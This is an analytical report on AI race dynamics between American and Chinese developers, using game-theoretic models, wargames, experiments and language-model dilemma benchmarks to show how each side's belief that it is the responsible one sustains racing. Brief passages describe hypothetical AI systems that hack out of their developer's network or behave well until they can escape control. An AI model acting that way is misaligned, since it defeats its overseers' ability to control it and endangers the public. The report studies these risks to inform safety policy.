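# Race dynamics between AI developers in different countries, and how each side's belief that it is the responsible one sustains them

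## Who is competing, for what, and what the puzzle is

Race dynamics in artificial intelligence (AI) are the pressure on competing developers to move faster, or take fewer precautions, because others may develop the technology first. This pressure exists between companies in the same country and between countries, above all the United States and China. Many of the people leading the competition also say that hurrying is dangerous. They may keep racing partly because each side believes it is more responsible than its rival, and so thinks it would be safer if it won.

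### The competitors

A frontier developer is a company or state project building AI at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, three American companies stand out: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of the index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also build large models.

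China has more competitors than the United States, and they change more often. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes four of the best-known Chinese developers: Alibaba with its Qwen models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) with GLM. All four release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The American leaders mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them.

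Private companies build most of the AI in the United States and China, but both governments are involved. Chan and Castillo (2026) report in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that American-led restrictions have cut China off from some of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. American officials also test foreign models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records a joint American and British test of how well a Chinese model can hack. The Chinese government has set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives an American view of their open release, calling it a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital.

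### How far apart they are

At the start of December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by scoring models on a common scale and finding the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

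A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Estimates from longer series are somewhat larger. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models from any country at four months since January 2026.

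Time is a better measure of the gap than percentage differences in test scores when the question is who gets somewhere first. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) gave that report's figure as 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3 percent. These are differences in test scores, and they are compatible with a lag of months. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. Kimi's 337 is about 8 percent below Fable's 368, but a different zero would change that percentage.

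Raschka's figure covers only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. It also compares open models with closed ones, so it can be used to measure the national gap only because the best open model is Chinese. It would leave out a stronger Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

An overall score can also hide large differences in particular skills. In the joint hacking assessment of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, lagged by six to seven months.

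Computing power also matters because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how large a successor it can train. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, a three-month lag is better evidence of how closely Chinese developers can follow American ones than of how fast they would progress on their own.

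### Three contests under one name

People often mean different things by "the AI race." *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by experts on security and AI, does not impose a single definition on its contributors, and it cites an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. Three contests matter most here.

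Commercial competition is for customers and revenue. Several companies can do well at once, and a cheap model that is nearly as good as the best one can outsell it, so a country can trail in capability and still gain market share. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

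Armed forces compete for advantage over each other through better drones, faster intelligence analysis, and stronger cyberattack and defence, and this competition has no set end point. Having the best model is only part of gaining that advantage, since an army also has to buy the system, trust it and train people to use it.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Those competing to build it first believe the race can be won, because whoever succeeds may gain a lead that nobody can later close.

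The same chips, data centers and researchers serve all three. A government cannot easily tell whether a rival's new data center will be used to sell office software, plan air strikes or train the next generation of AI. This ambiguity contributes to what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond.

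### Why being first might matter, and why accidents would not stay at home

The argument that a three-month lead could be decisive depends on compounding. AI that can do AI research helps its owner build the next system sooner, and that system helps with the one after it, so a small lead could widen. A state with such a lead might pull far ahead in economic growth or weapons. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes a state that feels pressure to strike first, even on incomplete information, because it believes a rival is close to AI that could neutralize the first state's nuclear deterrent.

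The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same volume that this fear overstates what AI can do. Defenders can hide, harden and disperse their weapons, and an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, so even a state with huge advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. A lead might also be short-lived, since Brundage expects that spies could steal the leading companies' models. If Fearon is right, being first is worth less than this fear implies, but his argument does less to slow the race, because governments act on what they believe being first is worth. Karl Mueller, another contributor, similarly argues that a state could launch a preventive attack because it fears a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if that ability is a fantasy.

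All sides share the danger of an accident, unlike the danger of losing the race. In most industries, a careless company harms its own customers and helps its rivals. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it, would endanger rivals too. Brundage gives the example of a system that hacks its way out of its developer's network to pursue a goal with less interference. Once it is on the open internet, its country of origin matters little. The same is true of a model that helps a terrorist group make a pathogen.

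Each country therefore has a stake in the other's safety work, much as each would rather the other kept its nuclear weapons secure. In Brundage's view, neither the US nor China would gain if the other's AI systems escaped human control. But a side that thinks its rival is careless also has a reason to try to win the race, and can regard winning as a safety measure.

### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this compactly. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a number for how much each player values each possible outcome. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between holding back and racing. In each cell below, the left number is how much A values the outcome and the right number is how much B values it. The numbers are invented.

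| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and by symmetry for B too, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Kreps sees this structure in openness about AI, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals may put itself at a disadvantage.

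The game changes if both developers fear an accident enough to value shared restraint at 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, because it gets 5 instead of the 4 it would get by racing. If B races, A still does best by racing. This game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and it has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Each developer prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it doubts that the other will.

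Whether A does better by holding back depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. If A puts that probability at *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Now suppose A considers B reckless and would regard B's winning alone as a calamity, worth −5 to A instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, holding back is better only when *p* is above seven eighths. A now needs more trust in B to hold back, even though A is no greedier and no less afraid of accidents than before.

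In reality, there are more than two developers, and each moves many times. They choose how careful to be as well as whether to race, and the researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the choice of how careful to be at the centre of their model. Real developers also have no given table of payoffs, so they may disagree about which game they are in.

### The puzzle

Suppose that all parties fear an unsafe race and each thinks itself careful. Why does the race continue?

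Both halves of the supposition have some support. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the United States and China were both voicing concern about AI's risks in September 2026. It is a version of the report in which Chan and Castillo describe the two countries as racing on regardless. Rival companies called for a slowdown that year. Brundage observes in Kreps and colleagues that AI companies often view one another with suspicion, and that some see themselves as safer, less ideological or more transparent versions of their competitors.

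Sarah Kreps questions whether speed is the problem. She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before very capable AI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that fast development that rivals can observe might be more stable than slow development in secret. Her argument depends on rivals being able to see one another's progress, and she concedes that some states may prefer to hide it.

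A large part of the answer may lie in the responsible-actor belief, this report's term for a party's belief that powerful AI would be in safer or better hands if that party built it before its rival did. "Safer" concerns accidents, as when a party thinks its own engineers are less likely to lose control of the AI. "Better" concerns use, as when a party thinks its rival would keep control of the AI but do something terrible with it. Two rivals can both be careful, but they cannot each be more careful than the other, so if both hold the belief about safety, at least one is wrong, though both may be sincere.

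Other motives also drive the competition. Companies want revenue, scientists want to be first, and nationalists want their country ahead. Learning that a rival is equally safe would not weaken these motives. But someone who races only because they believe they are the responsible one should lose their reason to race if they learn that the rival is just as careful and would use the technology just as well. They should also welcome a slowdown that binds both sides.

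Outsiders can rarely run that test. The motives mix within one company and often within one person, and the belief is convenient for anyone who would profit from winning. A developer racing out of conviction may buy the same chips and publish much the same safety statement as one racing for money, so a rival abroad has to decide how to respond without knowing which it faces.

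## How competition lowers precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how careful competing developers choose to be. Every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster, and none is more reckless by nature than another, but competition can still push their precautions close to zero.

### A model in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

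The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That is seldom enough to overtake a more capable rival if capabilities range up to 10, but if they range up to 0.1, it is always enough as long as the rival keeps its own precautions.

In the model, each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The teams agree on how dangerous each one's AI is, although real rivals often doubt each other's safety.

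Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Without this information, all the teams are in the same position, and in the symmetric Nash equilibrium they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

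To find that *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because a small change is less likely to decide the race when the range of capabilities is wider. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

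Teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and they stop where the two are equal:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, the formula gives 1 or more. No team then gains by cutting corners, so every team chooses complete safety.

Two teams with µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1 each choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50 percent risk of disaster. With five such teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. When teams do cut safety, they all cut it equally, so each is exactly as likely to win as if all had kept their precautions.

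### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Two teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities of up to µ = 2 both choose complete safety if they have no information, because µ equals *en*. The risk is then zero.

The risk rises to 1/3 if each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose unless it cuts corners. It also gives up little by doing so, since the extra danger matters only if it wins. Balancing gain against loss for each capability *x* gives a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *x*/2. A team with a capability of 1 accepts an even chance of disaster, and only a team at the maximum of 2 is completely safe. The stronger team still wins, and the probability density of its capability is *x*/2, so the overall risk is:

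∫₀² (1 − *x*/2)(*x*/2) d*x* = 1/3

When both capabilities are public, the risk is 5/12. Call the stronger team's lead Δ. To overtake, the weaker team must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's *s*, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The weaker team stops chasing when these are equal, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*, and that is the most safety the leader can afford. With *e* = 1, a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 leaves only a 10 percent chance of avoiding disaster. The density of the lead is (2 − Δ)/2, which makes small leads more common than large ones:

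∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12

These teams are safer when they don't know where they stand in the race, because each has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in. In many of those positions, it is so far ahead or behind that cutting corners wouldn't change the result. A team that learns the race is close has more reason to cut them, because doing so could decide who wins.

Adding a third team, with the same enmity and the same range of capabilities, makes all three cases more dangerous:

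| Risk of disaster (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0 | 1/3 |
| Each team knows only its own | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Every team knows every capability | 5/12 | 17/32 |

Adding teams either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged when capabilities are unknown or public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

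Teams' knowledge of capabilities can also be more dangerous when it is private than when it is public. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 50 percent when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 67 percent when capabilities are public, and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but no government can return to it.

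*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason to worry about the number of competitors. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, they spend less of it on safety and more on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that stays out might still be harmed by a rival's disaster.

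### Luck, and what rivals reveal

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. A developer with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 99 percent if it is 10.

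When states learn a rival's capability, they take more precautions if the gap is wide and fewer if it is narrow. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Training a larger version of a current AI system looks like the first case, which suggests that openness would make the race more dangerous. Openness looks safer if superintelligence needs a new idea.

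Uncertainty about a rival's progress can also be dangerous. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to the American government's uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

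Everyone can see the lag of about three months between released American and Chinese models, but not what developers hold back. A three-month lead would be ample if full precautions took a month, but far too short if they took two years.

A warning about danger can also reveal a laboratory's progress to its rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with solid evidence that its AI can do something dangerous. If the laboratory publishes a warning, outsiders can prepare defences, but a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In the model, laboratories with valuable leads stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up.

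Ding cites as an example Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

Ding proves that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the risk of a shared accident on balance, even after the competitor responds, if lowering that risk is the laboratory's only reward for warning. Such a laboratory would keep quiet if a warning made an accident more likely. The guarantee can fail if someone pays laboratories to report, because a laboratory may then gain from a warning that raises the risk.

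### How unsafe development spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory to find out which strategies would take over a population of competing developers. Players in such models need only copy whoever has been doing well, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model work out their best choice.

In this model, developers race in pairs over several rounds. They share a modest benefit in each round and compete for a large prize at the end. SAFE players pay a cost in every round. UNSAFE players avoid the cost and work faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Conditional players start SAFE and then copy their opponent's previous move.

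In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. In Han and colleagues' model, UNSAFE players work *k* times as fast as SAFE ones and suffer a setback with probability *p*. The model averages payoffs over time, so finishing *k* times sooner makes the prize worth *k* times as much. Two SAFE players each get half the prize, while two UNSAFE players each get *k*(1 − *p*) times that amount. Both players are therefore better off if both are safe when *k*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − 1/*k*.

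Safe development spreads only at a higher risk than that. A SAFE player gets half the prize against another SAFE player and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE player gets the whole prize against a SAFE player and half of it against another UNSAFE one, multiplied in both cases by *k*(1 − *p*). SAFE has the higher total across both kinds of opponent only when 3*k*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*k*).

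If UNSAFE players are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below a 33 percent risk, unsafe development spreads and leaves the players better off, because the time saved is worth the risk. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads on its own. In between, unsafe development spreads even though the players would all do better by developing safely.

Within that middle range, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when the setback risk is below 67 percent and a trust dilemma when it is between 67 and 78 percent. Unsafe development tends to prevail even in the trust dilemma, because a SAFE player who meets an UNSAFE one gets nothing.

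The more developers there are in a race, the more likely it is that at least one develops unsafely and wins. In short races with many developers, the range of conditions in which safe development spreads by itself disappears.

In long races, by contrast, the benefits along the way matter more than the prize at the end. Safe and conditional players then do well if unsafe work is likely to fail or if others are likely to discover it. When the danger is low, Han and colleagues find that players sometimes stay safe even though faster, riskier work would raise their average payoff. That average excludes harm to people outside the race, so it can't determine how much risk the public should accept.

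### What people do when they play the race

Models rest on assumptions about how players choose, so it helps to watch real players. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which two teams act as states and two as technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn the teams choose policies and assign researchers, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

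No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because most of the players in at least ten games worked in AI development or governance, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know a great deal about AI risk. Players acting as companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but near the end of the game they often ignored it until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it.

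Teams rarely agreed to slow down or build the technology together, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

The evidence has serious weaknesses. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper, and who had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They are more likely to remember correctly that no team delayed than how often teams did other things. The game is also built around a race, and teams often reached the most advanced AI only on the final turn, when delaying could have meant losing the chance to deploy it. Eight games were fully remote and none of the others took place in China, so the games are poor evidence of how Chinese officials would act.

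In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea with money-like payoffs and more control. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round, and unsafe development one and a half. The immediate payoff for unsafe development was 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

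Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the player's group.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players with a 90 percent ceiling were no safer than players with a 60 percent ceiling, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The first result also counts against the evolutionary model, although the rules of the two games differ somewhat. At the same speed advantage, the model's upper threshold is 78 percent, so safe development should have done better under the 90 percent ceiling than under the 60 percent one. Play was clearly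 less safe only under the 10 percent ceiling, which the researchers added later.

They then searched the data for other patterns. In one analysis, the odds that players would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain. It applied after rounds in which both players had been safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. In the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, even the effect of the opponent's move fell just short of significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal.

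Theory also gives reason to expect that the effect of being behind varies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a trailing state will not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or its rivals are only moderately hostile.

The experiment is tentative evidence that people match the risks their rivals take. It cannot show that they would risk everyone's safety, because a setback hurt only the player who had it, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones. Matching can also make rivals more cautious, since players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent made a safe move.

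### Language models as players

AI models may come to advise governments and companies on choices like these, or make some of them. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 dangerous situations, each written to match one of six standard two-player games. In one situation, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice.

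Each model played against itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of all cases, 57 percent of trust dilemmas and 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. The failures in trust dilemmas are more worrying, because there each player benefits from restraint as long as the other is also restrained.

The averages hide large differences between models, and a model's country of origin was a poor guide to how it played. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 98 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 8 percent for China's DeepSeek V3.2 and 2 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

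Presentation also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested option 91 percent of the time on average. A model advising on a weapons decision may recommend racing if it is given only a table of numbers, but not if it is told the human stakes.

Letting the models exchange messages did not always help. In games of chicken, where two players head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, it raised the crash rate from 6 to 26 percent, because a model that expected the other to swerve often went straight. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may play differently. The scenarios also allow only one move, so they do not show what a model would do after a rival broke a promise.

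### Does safety really cost speed?

In all these models, precautions put a developer at a disadvantage. Real developers, however, also have commercial reasons to be careful, since customers avoid products that fail. In a discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model on the forum LessWrong, under *ai arms race*, one commenter argued that an AI would have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. Some safety work also improves the product. For instance, training an AI to follow instructions makes it easier to control and to sell.

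A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this objection matters. Suppose that safety up to some level *r* does not slow development, because anything less reliable would slow the developers or drive away their customers. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *r* or µ/(*en*), whichever is larger. In the original model, five teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2. If *r* is 0.6, they choose 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 80 to 40 percent. That is a large improvement, but competition still leads teams to drop the precautions that customers do not pay for.

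The value of *r* depends on which failures buyers notice. A coding assistant that deletes files will lose customers quickly. But a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, or one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control, may still serve ordinary customers well. Buyers also have little evidence about kinds of disaster that have never happened.

The objection is strongest in commercial competition, where revenue arrives steadily and a bad reputation lasts. Han and colleagues reach a similar result for long races, in which most developers take precautions if they are likely to be caught cutting corners. In a short race for superintelligence, lost sales along the way matter little compared with the final prize, and the model's thresholds for safe development no longer depend on the chance of being caught. Where customers provide no pressure, it might help to follow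 Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion of steering research towards kinds of AI for which cutting corners saves little time.

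## How doubting a rival's safety works like hostility

Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement of their model but do not pursue it, so their teams never doubt each other's safety. A simple version of this refinement needs only one extra number. In this version, a team that doubts its rivals' precautions cuts corners exactly as if it were more hostile to them. This extension is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

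### Adding distrust to the model

In the original model, when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, each team gains *se* if it wins rather than a rival, where *s* is the safety level they share and *e* is the enmity between them.

Now suppose each team thinks its rivals' precautions work only *t* times as well as its own. The letter stands for trust: *t* is 1 if the team trusts its rivals as much as itself and 0 if it expects their AI to cause a disaster for certain. The team still values its own victory at *s*. But it thinks a rival's AI would be safe only with probability *ts*, so it values the rival's victory at *ts*(1 − *e*). The gain from winning becomes:

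*s* − *ts*(1 − *e*) = *sE*, where *E* = 1 − *t*(1 − *e*)

The effective enmity, *E*, replaces *e* throughout the earlier derivation, so teams now choose *s* = µ/(*En*), or complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more. *E* equals *e* when a team fully trusts its rivals, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the team has no trust in them, even if it bears them no ill will.

Two teams with µ = 1 and a low enmity (*e* = 0.2) both choose complete safety if they trust each other fully. If each thinks the other's precautions work only 0.4 times as well as its own (*t* = 0.4), *E* rises to 0.68, both choose a safety level of about 0.74, and the risk of disaster is 26 percent. Removing the enmity but not the distrust lowers the risk only to about 17 percent, and with five such teams it is 67 percent.

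These figures assume that each team is right about itself and wrong about its rival. If the teams are instead right about each other and wrong about themselves, each team's precautions work only 0.4 times as well as it believes. The two teams with an enmity of 0.2 would then face a 71 percent risk, while each thought its own project was 74 percent safe.

The same substitution works when teams know something about capabilities:

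| Risk of disaster (two teams, *e* = 0.2, µ = 1) | Full trust | *t* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 26% |
| Each team knows only its own | 44% | 60% |
| Every team knows every capability | 19% | 53% |

A little doubt can be harmless. When nobody knows any capabilities, two teams with no enmity and µ = 1 stay completely safe as long as *t* is at least 0.5. Five such teams need a *t* of at least 0.8. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 stay completely safe only if neither doubts the other.

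Doubt matters most between rivals who would otherwise get along. At maximum enmity, *t* drops out of the formula, because the team already regards a rival's safe success as a disaster. Proof that Chinese engineers are careful will not reassure an American official who thinks a well-controlled Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as a runaway one, and the same holds for a Chinese official who thinks this way about the United States. Two companies in one country probably have less enmity towards each other, so doubts about safety could account for more of their racing.

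Doubt also raises the risk more when it is mutual. Suppose only one of the two teams in the first example has doubts, and both know this. The trusting team stays completely safe, the doubtful one chooses a safety level of 0.93, and the risk is about 4 percent. If both teams had doubts but each responded as though the other were still completely safe, both would choose 0.93 and the risk would be 7 percent. The rest of the 26 percent risk comes from each team cutting safety further in response to the other's cuts.

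An outsider who saw only the safety levels could not tell a trusting team with an enmity of 0.68 from a doubtful one with an enmity of 0.2. The remedies differ, because evidence about a rival's precautions can raise *t* but does not resolve a conflict of values. Modesty about its own precautions would also lower a team's effective enmity. A team with an enmity of 0.2 that thought its rival's precautions were 1.25 times as good as its own would have an effective enmity of zero.

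Because the percentages depend on invented inputs, they are useful for seeing the direction of distrust's effect but not for estimating its size among real developers.

### A choice between pausing and racing

Governments may have to decide whether to pause or race, rather than how careful to be. Suppose two governments each make this choice once. In this example, which also uses invented numbers, each values its own safe win at 1, the rival's safe win at 0.5, a joint pause at 0.85 and a disaster at 0. A government that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

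The table gives the expected value to one side under two sets of beliefs. In both sets, the average safety of the two projects is 60 percent.

| | Both projects 60% safe | Own project 80% safe, rival's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Both race | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will pause. In the first column, pausing gains 0.25 if the rival also pauses and loses 0.15 if the rival races. Pausing is better when 0.25*p* is more than 0.15(1 − *p*), so a side must be more than 37.5 percent sure that its rival will pause. In the second column, pausing gains only 0.05 if the rival pauses and loses 0.30 if it races, so a side must be about 86 percent sure.

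Both sides still agree that a joint pause is the best outcome, but they now need far more trust to sustain one than governments with the same view of the risk would need.

Most of the change comes from a side's confidence in itself. If a side kept its estimate of its own safety at 60 percent and lowered only its estimate of its rival's to 40, it would need to be 44 percent sure that the rival would pause. If it raised only its own estimate to 80 percent, it would need to be 83 percent sure, because with these payoffs, racing alone at 80 percent safety is worth almost as much as the joint pause. The exact split would differ with other payoffs.

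A shared estimate of safety would help even if it were wrong. Two governments that both thought every project was 80 percent safe would need to be 80 percent sure of each other, and two that both thought every project was 40 percent safe would need to be only 18 percent sure. When each side applies the higher figure to its own project and the lower one to its rival's, it needs more assurance than it would under either shared estimate.

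If each side becomes slightly more confident in its own safety, the trust dilemma can turn into a prisoner's dilemma even though the technology hasn't changed. Suppose each side thinks itself 90 percent safe and its rival 30 percent safe. Racing alone is then worth 0.90 to each side, compared with 0.85 for a joint pause, so assurance no longer helps, because a government would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

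### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no agreement could hold because each side would do better by breaking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and dispute this view in *Against racing to AGI*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept most of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else. They argue that racing would still be a bad bet for the likely winner, because it raises the chance of losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, and a government's own choices affect what its opponent does.

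Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the power that motivates a race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. A rival that expected to be overpowered might attack before the project was finished. Success would also give the few people in charge of the AI enough power to override their own country's democracy. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and should want to build it only if it expects others to.

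Katzke and Futerman's example of such a trust dilemma gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still work.

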